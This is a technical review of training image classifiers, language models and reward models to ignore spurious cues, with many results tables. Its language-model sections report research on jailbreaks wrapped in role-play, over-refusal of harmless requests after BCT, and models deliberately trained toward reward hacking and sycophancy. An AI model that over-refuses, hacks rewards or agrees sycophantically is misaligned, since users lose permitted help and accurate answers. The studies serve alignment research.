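Before any edits, a helpful background offsets a misleading object, so the shape determines the prediction. Once the model ignores the background, the object outweighs the shape, and the model makes a new error although its weight on the object hasn't changed. Alavi proved that covering more cues in this setting never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. In the X-ray example, however, erasing the tag did move weight to the contrast. The gaps in UrbanCars don't distinguish between these two causes.

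The predicted pattern also appeared in photographs. Alavi trained a ResNet-50 on the watermarked version of Waterbirds with different edits.

| Cues covered | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

When the test was repeated with a CLIP vision transformer, a more modern architecture, the average changes were in the predicted directions, whether the whole network or only a new last layer was trained. However, the test used planted cues and only two classes. It is less clear how natural cues interact. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, leaves that question to future work, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, says it remains unclear how best to remove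 shortcuts from models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned.

### Combining edits

Training with edits to every known cue is meant to keep a model from moving to another one, but the edits can interfere with each other. For instance, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble therefore trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, on top of shared features. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new image contains and weights the layers accordingly.

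The next table compares this design with a single last layer trained on all the edits. It shows how many points ImageNet accuracy drops with each change.

| Training | Watermark | Altered texture | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| One last layer, all edits | 6.7 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| Ensemble, equal weights | 17.8 | 66.5 | 4.8 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

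A single layer dealt with the watermark almost as well, but it barely reduced reliance on backgrounds. The ensemble's advantage depends on recognising the kind of change, because with equal weights the ensemble lost most of its protection against watermarks. It may therefore help little with a change that none of the edits imitates. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images barely changed, at 76.3% compared with 76.4%.

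In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, Alavi planted eight cues and covered four. When only the uncovered cues were misleading, accuracy was an average of 42 points lower than with training without edits. But a trainer doesn't always have to cover every cue. In the UrbanCars example, if the car's shape were right 97% of the time, its log-odds would be 3.5, enough to outweigh either cue alone, so covering one of them would prevent the errors.

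Each additional edit is another chance to change an image's true label by mistake. Alavi simulated this on the watermarked version of Waterbirds by pasting in a bird of the other class and keeping the old label. With only the background covered, making 5% of the edits wrong in this way reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Covering both cues made training more tolerant of these errors, because the model had no remaining cue it could use to fit the wrong labels. A consistency loss made the damage worse, since it trains the model to give the same output for two different birds. With both cues covered and 10% of the edits wrong, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the consistency loss and 96.9% without it.

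Even perfect edits can lower accuracy when the genuine feature is weak. In another version of the cat-and-dog test, with four planted cues, ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on images like the training set and 0% on the worst group. Edits covering all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% the network could achieve from the animals alone. Under ordinary training, the network had used the cues to correctly classify many animals it couldn't recognise.

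## Training language models and reward models to ignore cues

A language model often changes its answer to a question when the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance, because the model's answer changes when only the user's stated preference does.

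Hints are easier to edit than image backgrounds because a program can add or delete the hint sentence exactly, without leaving a ragged outline or smooth patch. But users are sometimes right, and a model that ignores a correct hint may get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

Consistency training pairs a clean prompt, which contains only the question, with a wrapped prompt, which adds a cue. The trainer records how the model handles the clean prompt, then trains the model to handle the wrapped prompt the same way. The target is the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt, whether right or wrong.

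### Four things to match

**Output tokens.** Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced, trains the model on the text of its own answers. The model first answers the clean prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes that answer $y$ more likely after the wrapped prompt, with the loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid \text{wrapped})$.

**Residual activations.** Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT). For each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual activations, and updates it at every layer. With $h_{\theta,t,l}$ for the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, the ACT loss is

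$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(\text{clean})\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ are the parameters in training and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ are the original ones, which stay fixed.

The average covers only the matching tokens at the end of the two prompts, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically. The tokens of the cue have no counterpart in the clean prompt. The loss is hardly needed for tokens before the cue, since a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. The loss therefore covers the whole question when the cue comes first, but may cover only the marker that ends the prompt when the cue comes last.

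Irpan and colleagues first checked that matching activations could work. They copied the clean prompt's activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying and 65% when they copied only one layer's activations.

An attention head is a part of the model that assigns weights to earlier tokens and copies information from them. Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalises differences between the two prompts in the weights each head gives to the question. It doesn't directly constrain the information the heads copy.

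**Sampled answer rates.** Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The trainer samples many answers to both prompts and measures how often each prompt produces the cued letter. If the rate is $\hat p$ with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ without it, an answer to the wrapped prompt earns

$$r = -(\hat p - p_{\text{ref}})(c - \hat p),$$

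where $c$ is 1 if the answer is the cued letter and 0 otherwise. Suppose a hint raises the share of B answers from 20% to 60%. Each B then earns $-0.4 \times 0.4 = -0.16$ and every other answer earns $0.24$. The rewards vanish once the two rates are equal.

RMCT doesn't constrain which of the other letters the model gives. A model that answers D to every question also has equal rates.

The choice of prompt pairs matters too. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) studied models that answer causal-reasoning questions differently when placeholders such as $X_1$ replace names such as "husband" and "alarm". Training on both versions with the correct answer closed most of the gap between them on questions like those in training. A generic consistency loss widened the gap. It compared two passes over the same prompt with different internal units switched off, so training never included the change of names.

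### Fewer wrong agreements, more refusals

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on questions where the user prefers a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, again with wrong suggestions. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer.

| Model | Original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
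| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Using fresh training targets helped limit this change. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5, an older model, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

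They also applied both methods to jailbreaks, prompts that hide a harmful request inside a role-play or other wrapper. Each training pair consisted of a plain request that the model refused and a wrapped version that it answered. On one set of harmful requests, BCT reduced Gemini's compliance rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%.

BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On two sets of requests that only look harmful, the share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% and from 98.1% to 73.1%. The sets have only 86 and 105 requests, but the second drop is too large to be chance. Every training target was a refusal, so the model could lower its loss by refusing more readily as well as by ignoring the wrapper. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the drop to their rule for selecting models, and expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training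 data would reduce it.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

Because every suggestion in the sycophancy tests was wrong, a model could score well by ignoring all suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct suggestions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They applied all four methods to the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, with two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training cue came before the question and suggested an answer, which was correct for 239 of the questions.

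The next table shows how often a cue toward a wrong answer made the model switch to that answer, on questions it answers correctly without a cue. The "other cues" are five types that did not appear in training, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation or an argument for a wrong option.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
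| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

All four methods worked on the trained cue but transferred less well to other cues. RMCT transferred best, although on Gemma much of its advantage came from a preference for one letter. After RMCT training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions when there was no cue, so hints for A, B or C had less effect. RMCT also made Gemma give the same answer to every question at the five highest of the seven learning rates that Gupta and colleagues tried.

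After BCT, one of the other cues, an argument for a wrong option, misled Llama 74.3% of the time, up from 50.9%, and Gemma 82.3%, up from 73.7%. This resembles the image classifiers that lost one cue and made more errors because of another. But fine-tuning Llama on the same answers without any cue also raised the average rate at which the other cues misled it, from 42.1% to 54.5%, so the fine-tuning itself may be the cause.

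To compare correct and wrong cues fairly, Gupta and colleagues used questions that the models got wrong without a cue. They suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one, and measured how often the models gave the suggested answer before and after training.

| Training | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
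| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones, because ignoring the cue minimises all four losses. With BCT, the training target was Gemma's own answer to the clean prompt, which contradicted the hint in 144 of the 239 questions with a correct hint.

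The hints in this training set were also poor evidence, since they were right for 20% of the questions and a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time. Training a model on the true answers would have done little to encourage following the hints either. The experiment therefore shows how these methods work with unreliable hints, and mostly correct hints might give different results.

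### The place of the cue

Gupta and colleagues then moved the cue to other places in the prompt. The table shows how much of the original tendency to follow wrong cues each method removed. A negative figure means the model followed wrong cues more often after training than before.

| Model and training | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
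| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

The protection was usually strong when the cue was in the same position as in training, but weakened when the cue came after the options. RMCT on Llama was the exception. Most of RMCT's apparent protection on Gemma at these later positions came from the model's preference for answering D. When Gupta and colleagues counted every wrong answer as following the cue and excluded questions whose correct answer was the model's favourite letter, RMCT removed only 18% of the cue's effect when the cue came just after the options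 and 10% when it came at the end.

Among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. So this difference doesn't arise just because cues near the end of a prompt are stronger to begin with.

A possible explanation is that a language model processes text in order, so a cue can affect only the tokens after it. If the cue comes first, training can reduce its effect on the activations of any later token. If it comes after the options, the model has already processed the question and options without it, so changing how those tokens respond to a cue makes no difference.

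Gupta and colleagues found some evidence for this in the models' internals. Earlier work had identified a circuit of a few attention heads through which cues affect the answer. Some of these heads attend to the cued letter, and others pass its effect on. For ACT and AttCT, most of the protection came from layers before this circuit. Copying the attention weights of one block of those layers into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers. Copying the layers after the circuit reproduced at most 8%.

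The models still used the circuit after training. When cues still caused errors, Gupta and colleagues reset the circuit's heads to their values on the clean prompt. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method, compared with 82% for the original Gemma and 65% for the original Llama. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Most of the remaining errors came from cue types that were not in training, which suggests that training reduces the effect of familiar cues while other cues still affect the answer through the same circuit.

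### Attempts to make the model selective

A selective model resists wrong cues but still follows correct ones. Gupta and colleagues counted a method as selective if it reduced the influence of wrong cues by at least five percentage points and reduced the influence of correct cues by at most half as much as that of wrong ones. They tried two versions of BCT whose targets depend on the cue.

One version treats the hint as evidence whose reliability is known. If hints are right with probability $r$ and there are $K$ options, this version multiplies the model's original probability for the hinted option by $r$ and the probability of each other option by $(1-r)/(K-1)$. It then rescales the results to sum to one and draws the target from them. With $r = 0.8$ and four options, an answer the model originally gave 10% of the time becomes the target 57% of the time when the hint points to it.

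The other version uses the correct labels. It keeps the model's own answer when that answer is right, replaces a wrong answer when the hint is right, and drops the remaining examples.

Two further versions changed the training set-up. One placed the cue at all four positions. The other computed the training loss only on the answer, whereas standard BCT here also included the prompt. The table gives the reduction in the cue's influence on Gemma in percentage points, averaged over the four positions.

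| Version of BCT | Wrong cues | Correct cues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.4 | 38.4 |
| Hint as evidence, $r = 0.8$ | 19.1 | 27.6 |
| Correct labels | 22.9 | 24.3 |
| Cue at all four positions | 53.4 | 66.8 |
| Loss on the answer only | 56.5 | 65.2 |

None of the changes was selective. The first two mostly weakened the whole effect, and on Llama neither lowered the influence of wrong cues by as much as five points. Placing the cue at all four positions extended the protection to the end of the prompt, where it removed 93% of cue following on Gemma and 55% on Llama, but on Llama it also halved the protection against cues at the front. The model trained with a loss on the answer only also resisted cues at the end of the prompt well, although all its training cues were at the front. The position effect therefore depends on details of the training as well as on where the cues appear.

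The wording "I believe the answer is B" doesn't indicate whether B is right. To be selective about when to follow the hint, a model would have to use something else, such as its confidence in its own answer, and 1,213 examples may be too few for it to learn that. Gupta and colleagues cite Qian Wang and colleagues, who used hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers regardless of the hint. Their models kept performing well when the hint was right. In that set-up, ignoring the cue isn't enough to earn the highest reward.

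### When the clean answer is already bad

Consistency training copies the model's behaviour on clean prompts, so it helps only if that behaviour is good. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak pairs in which the model had refused the plain request. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, instead started with 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways:

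- Reward hacking: the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment: after training on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, the model gives harmful answers on other subjects.
- Spurious correlation: the model uses the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review to predict its rating.
- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

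Of the seven consistency methods tested, only ACT and BCT use prompts with and without a cue. The other five train the model on its own outputs after selecting or revising them. For example, one keeps the most probable of three answers, another keeps answers that agree across formats, and a third has the model revise a draft.

The table shows the share of runs in which the bad behaviour became less common and the average percentage-point change for ACT and BCT.

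| Behaviour | Runs with a decrease, all methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The five methods without cue pairs changed reliance on the spurious correlation by less than four points on average. ACT and BCT changed it more, but in opposite directions, and neither change was statistically significant. Both methods increased sycophancy, but only ACT's increase was significant.

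Africa and Mani explain the pattern by how stable each behaviour is. Agreeing with the user produces much the same reply however the trainer samples or rephrases, so consistency training reinforces it. Reward hacking takes many forms, so consistency training tends to remove it. As evidence, they compared the training answers that a small and a large Llama model produced for the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison is only indirect support, because it is between two models, not within one model under the changes that a consistency method makes.

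As a control, Africa and Mani trained each model on a single answer it had generated for each prompt, with no selection or revision. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, so training on the model's own text accounts for some of the improvement. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas it rose by 4.2 points with the method that keeps the most probable answer and by 7.8 points with the method that revises a draft. Selection and revision therefore seem to cause the increases.

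For ACT and BCT, they suggest that the answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic, unlike those of the ordinary models that Irpan and colleagues trained. It isn't clear how this would happen in every case, since the clean prompt in their printed example contains no user answer for the model to agree with. The starting model seems to matter. Across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning but barely changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

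### Reward models and Crome

A reward model gives a score $R(Q, A)$ to an answer $A$ to a question $Q$. Developers use this score to train language models, which can learn to exploit any spurious cue that affects it. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers that people have ranked. They convert the difference in scores, $\Delta = R(Q, A_1) - R(Q, A_2)$, into a probability $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ that people prefer $A_1$. If the answers people prefer happen to be longer, the reward model can learn to reward length.

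*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Crome, a method that adds two kinds of pairs to the training data. To make the label-changing pairs, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The better version gets the "preferred" label. As with the human-edited sentence pairs, this teaches the reward model to respond to the edited quality.

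A clearer answer is often longer, though, so the pair could also teach the model to prefer length. Crome therefore reuses the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. It does the same with pairs from the original data. For a tie, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal. (The paper's formula for the combined loss has an extra minus sign, which would reward large differences.)

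The tied pairs work if the score is a simple sum. Suppose a model adds $a$ points for relevance and $b$ points for each extra sentence. When two answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither is relevant, so only length separates their scores, and the tie pushes $b$ towards zero. But a nonlinear model could satisfy all the ties by giving every irrelevant answer the same low score, and still reward length among relevant answers. The tied pairs also can't remove a cue on which the two answers never differ.

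Srivastava and colleagues tested two other kinds of tied pair. They made the first by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. This method misses style features that change along with the content. They made the second by paraphrasing a single answer, which can accidentally change its quality.

Crome was compared with RRM, an earlier augmentation method with less targeted pairs, by training reward models on a large preference dataset. When the reward models were based on Gemma-2-9B and compared the two answers directly, Crome ranked 87.8% of pairs correctly on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. On reWordBench, which changes the inputs in ways such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text, Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 changes.

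Much of the gain on the altered inputs reflects better ranking in general. Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy moving from RewardBench to reWordBench and RRM lost 21.5%, so they differed little in robustness. The best kind of tied pair also depended on the test, with unrelated questions giving the best average on RewardBench and rewrites with matched content giving the best average on reWordBench.

### Separating the score from everything else

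Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use no edited pairs. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into a "causal" part $z^c$ and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$, and computes the score from $z^c$ alone. Training combines four pressures:

- $z^c$ must predict which answer people preferred.
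- A penalty limits how much information each part carries.
- A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original description from both parts together.
- A second scoring network tries to predict the preference from $z^{nc}$, and the encoder learns to make it fail.

None of these pressures distinguishes a genuine quality from a spurious cue that predicts preferences equally well. If people preferred longer answers in the training data, length helps $z^c$ predict the preference, and the second network's success would push length out of $z^{nc}$. The objective could therefore place length in $z^c$, which determines the score. The split removes cues that don't help predict preferences, or that help too little to justify the information needed to encode them, but it can leave the strongest spurious cues in place.

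CausalRM did better in experiments than one would expect from this argument. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and equally often to both in the test data. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM, compared with training and testing on unaltered data. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but doesn't split it, lost 4.0 points, so limiting information may explain part of the protection. The phrase was also only a partly reliable cue in training, so a model could do better by using the content.

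CausalRM's average score on mathematical solutions also hardly varied with their length, unlike the other models' scores. But the test compared different solutions of different lengths, rather than longer and shorter versions of the same solution with the same content, so it doesn't establish that the score is invariant to length.

### Rewriting the rewrite

To measure how much a reward model depends on an attribute such as politeness, a developer can have a language model rewrite answers without it and compare the scores. But the rewriter, like the tools that remove objects from images, leaves traces, such as tidier grammar, that can affect the score. *RATE* (2024), by Reber and colleagues, handles these imperfect counterfactuals with rewrites of rewrites.

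Comparing two rewrites can cancel the rewriter's traces. Suppose politeness adds $\beta$ to the score and the traces add $\gamma$. Leaving out everything else, a polite original scores $\beta$ and its impolite rewrite scores $\gamma$. The difference is $\beta - \gamma$, which understates the effect of politeness if $\gamma$ is positive. Rewriting the impolite version to make it polite again gives a score of $\beta + \gamma$. Both rewrites carry the traces, so the difference between them is $\beta$.

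This measurement doesn't change the reward model, which keeps using every cue until a developer acts on the result. The same comparison could supply training pairs in which both texts have been rewritten, so that the rewriter's traces no longer mark the edited one. The traces cancel out only if every rewrite leaves the same ones. If the rewriter makes a text longer whenever it adds politeness, the measured difference includes the effect of the extra length, which looks like an effect of politeness.

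## Testing which invariance was learned

Testing whether a model has stopped using a spurious cue requires edits that the model did not train on. A model that answers correctly when the training edit is applied to new images may only have learned to recognise that edit, and may still use the cue in every image without it.

### Training edits against test edits

The numbers in this table are invented. Four models sort waterbirds from landbirds. The bird alone is enough to identify the class in 90% of photographs, and the background matches the bird in 95%. The first three models use the background whenever the image shows land or water. When it shows neither, they use the bird if they were trained on that background fill and otherwise predict at random. The fourth model always uses the bird.

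| Training edit | Originals | Grey fill | Coloured static | Random swap | Opposite background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Grey fill | 95% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Coloured static | 95% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Random swap | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Each of the three models trained on edits scores 90% on its own training edit, but the other scores in their rows show that two of them still rely on the background. The model that doesn't use the background scores lowest on the originals, because the background is a helpful cue there.

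Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured the scores for a table of this kind using networks trained to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures were partly covered by a translucent watermark. In another, the watermark appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared. The scores are areas under the curve, where 50 is chance.

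| Watermark in training | Test: predicts the class | Test: unrelated to the class | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the class | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Unrelated to the class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The network that relies on the watermark has the highest score in the table. It lost 13 points when the watermark no longer predicted the class, but only 6 when the watermark was absent. Removing a cue from every image is therefore a weaker test than keeping it but making it uninformative. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used both tests on medical images, and all its models did better on images without the cue than on images where the cue was uninformative.

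### Leaving out one corruption

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, measured how much training on many image corruptions helps with one left out. They took a network trained on clean handwritten digits, fine-tuned it on 30 of their 31 corruptions and tested it on the remaining one. Averaged over all 31 choices, accuracy on the left-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, compared with 98.0% after fine-tuning on all 31.

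The small average gain hides large changes in both directions, as these five corruptions show.

| Test corruption | Trained on clean digits | Trained on all the others | Trained on this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shifted sideways or up and down | 56.3% | 87.4% | 99.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| Only the edges drawn | 67.2% | 74.0% | 99.1% |
| Digit rescaled | 96.0% | 85.4% | 99.4% |
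| Light and dark reversed in a central stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% | 99.3% |

The loss on stripes may have come from another of the 31 corruptions, which reverses light and dark in the whole image. A network that has learned to handle fully reversed digits as a separate case has no good rule for an only partly reversed digit.

### Measuring how far the test is from the training

Leaving the test corruption out of training isn't enough to show which invariance a model learned if training includes something similar. For example, an augmentation that overlays shifted copies of an image produces an effect much like motion blur. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) therefore measured the distance between training edits and test corruptions.

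They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with only standard augmentation and used the activations in its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, as a description of image $x$. The average change in those activations then describes an edit $t$:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

Let $A$ be a large sample of edits from a training scheme, and let $c$ range over random versions of a test corruption. The minimal sample distance is

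$$d = \min_{a \in A}\, \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert,$$

the distance from the average corruption to the closest training edit.

An experiment shows why the minimal sample distance uses the closest edit instead of the average one. Networks trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur were tested on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the training and test averages grew steadily, but the error and the minimal sample distance stayed low until the share was almost zero. A few similar examples in training are enough for a network to cope with a corruption.

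They then formed 512 training schemes from every combination of nine simple transforms and ranked them by their distance from each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and test error was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption generally gave lower error on it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies widely between ordinary images. Human judgement of similarity is a poor substitute for such a measure. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed completely on uniform noise, even though people find the two similar.

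If robustness depends on how similar the test corruptions are to the perturbations used in training, a good score on ImageNet-C may not carry over to other corruptions. To check this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept ten whose features were far from those of the ImageNet-C corruptions. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates.

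| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Noise from Rusak and colleagues' generator | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| AugMix, which blends chains of simple transforms | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts images inside a second network | 41.0% | 48.3% |

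Training with noise in patches reduced the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the set of ten new corruptions. AugMix, which covers a wider range of changes, reduced it by 8.9 and 5.3 points. The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general, because five strong models that don't depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on them. But the averages depend heavily on two of the ten new corruptions. Without those two, AutoAugment and patch noise would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, about the same as the 57.4% for standard training.

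Researchers still use the dissimilar corruptions alongside the original ones, as in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025). The ranking of methods can also depend on the dataset. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that DeepAugment does poorly on CIFAR but very well on ImageNet.

Few corruptions are easy to rule out of the training data of models trained on web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a very large web collection, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They designed six distortions that should be rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other photographs or covering it with stickers. A large vision transformer that was 99.8% accurate on undistorted images scored 45.2% on the tiles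 and 24.6% on the stickers. After fine-tuning on the same distortions, it scored 80.6% and 67.4%. The later scores alone would greatly overstate how well the original model handles unfamiliar distortions.

The best of the 58 models in that study matched or beat the best human observers, but Li, Klein and colleagues think the models "in all likelihood" use background pixels to do so. Robustness to strange distortions therefore does not show that a model ignores the background.

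### Changing the cue

Another way to test a claimed invariance is to present the same cue in a different form. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) trained classifiers not to rely on artefacts such as rulers and dark corners in photographs of skin. The benefit was clear on test images where these artefacts were associated with the opposite diagnosis from in training. It was smaller on separate collections, some of which contained different artefacts, including another style of ruler.

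Moving a cue can also show how narrow an invariance is. Language models trained to ignore a hint placed before the question mostly went back to following it when it was placed after the answer options.

Making the cue stronger can expose reliance too slight to cause many errors at the cue's usual strength. In the linear example with a tinted background, a consistency loss on random swaps left some weight on the tint, and accuracy was 69% when the tint was wrong. Doubling the strength of the wrong tint reduces accuracy to 50%, and tripling it reduces accuracy to 31%. A model with no weight on the tint would score 84% at every strength. However, a test edit must not be so strong that it destroys the evidence for the right answer. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because it often obscures the object.

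### Photographs in which the cue is missing or reversed

Testing with natural photographs avoids the traces that editing leaves. *SpurLens* compared pictures of the same kind of object with and without a spurious cue, and every multimodal model it tested was less accurate without the cue. The drop in accuracy varied greatly between classes, so an average can hide severe reliance on the cue in a few of them.

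But natural photographs differ in more than the cue. CounterAnimals is a test set of 45 kinds of animal photographed against common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and uncommon ones, such as polar bears on dirt. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two groups comes from the background. For one CLIP model, the gap was 15.0 percentage points on the full photographs and still 8.5 points after a segmentation model isolated the animal and everything else was replaced with grey. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traces CLIP's errors on CounterAnimals partly to unusual viewpoints, differences in scale and confusion between similar categories.

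On UrbanCars, whose designers controlled the cues, isolating the car in the same way raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 100%. Someone testing on natural photographs can therefore repeat the test with the cue removed from both halves. Any remaining gap must have another cause, although the grey fill may affect the model.

### Edits that should change the answer

A model can pass every test described so far by ignoring too much. Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer to ignore attached material. It learned to do so, but it also became less responsive to attachments that changed the correct answer. Their study shows that a badly chosen control can completely miss this loss of responsiveness.

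The training used attachments through one link, which never change the original answer. The first of two controls used an attachment through two links, and an exact algorithm confirmed that the answer had changed. The second attached nothing and instead lowered the weight of an unused link enough that it replaced another link in the answer.

The first column of numbers below shows how often the model wrongly changed its answer. The other two show how often it responded when the correct answer had changed. All graphs had 16 points, with 16 more in each attachment.

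| Training | One-link attachment, wrong changes | Two-link attachment, responses | Lowered weight, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Edited copies with correct labels | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Edited copies and a strong consistency loss | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong consistency loss without labels for the copies | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |

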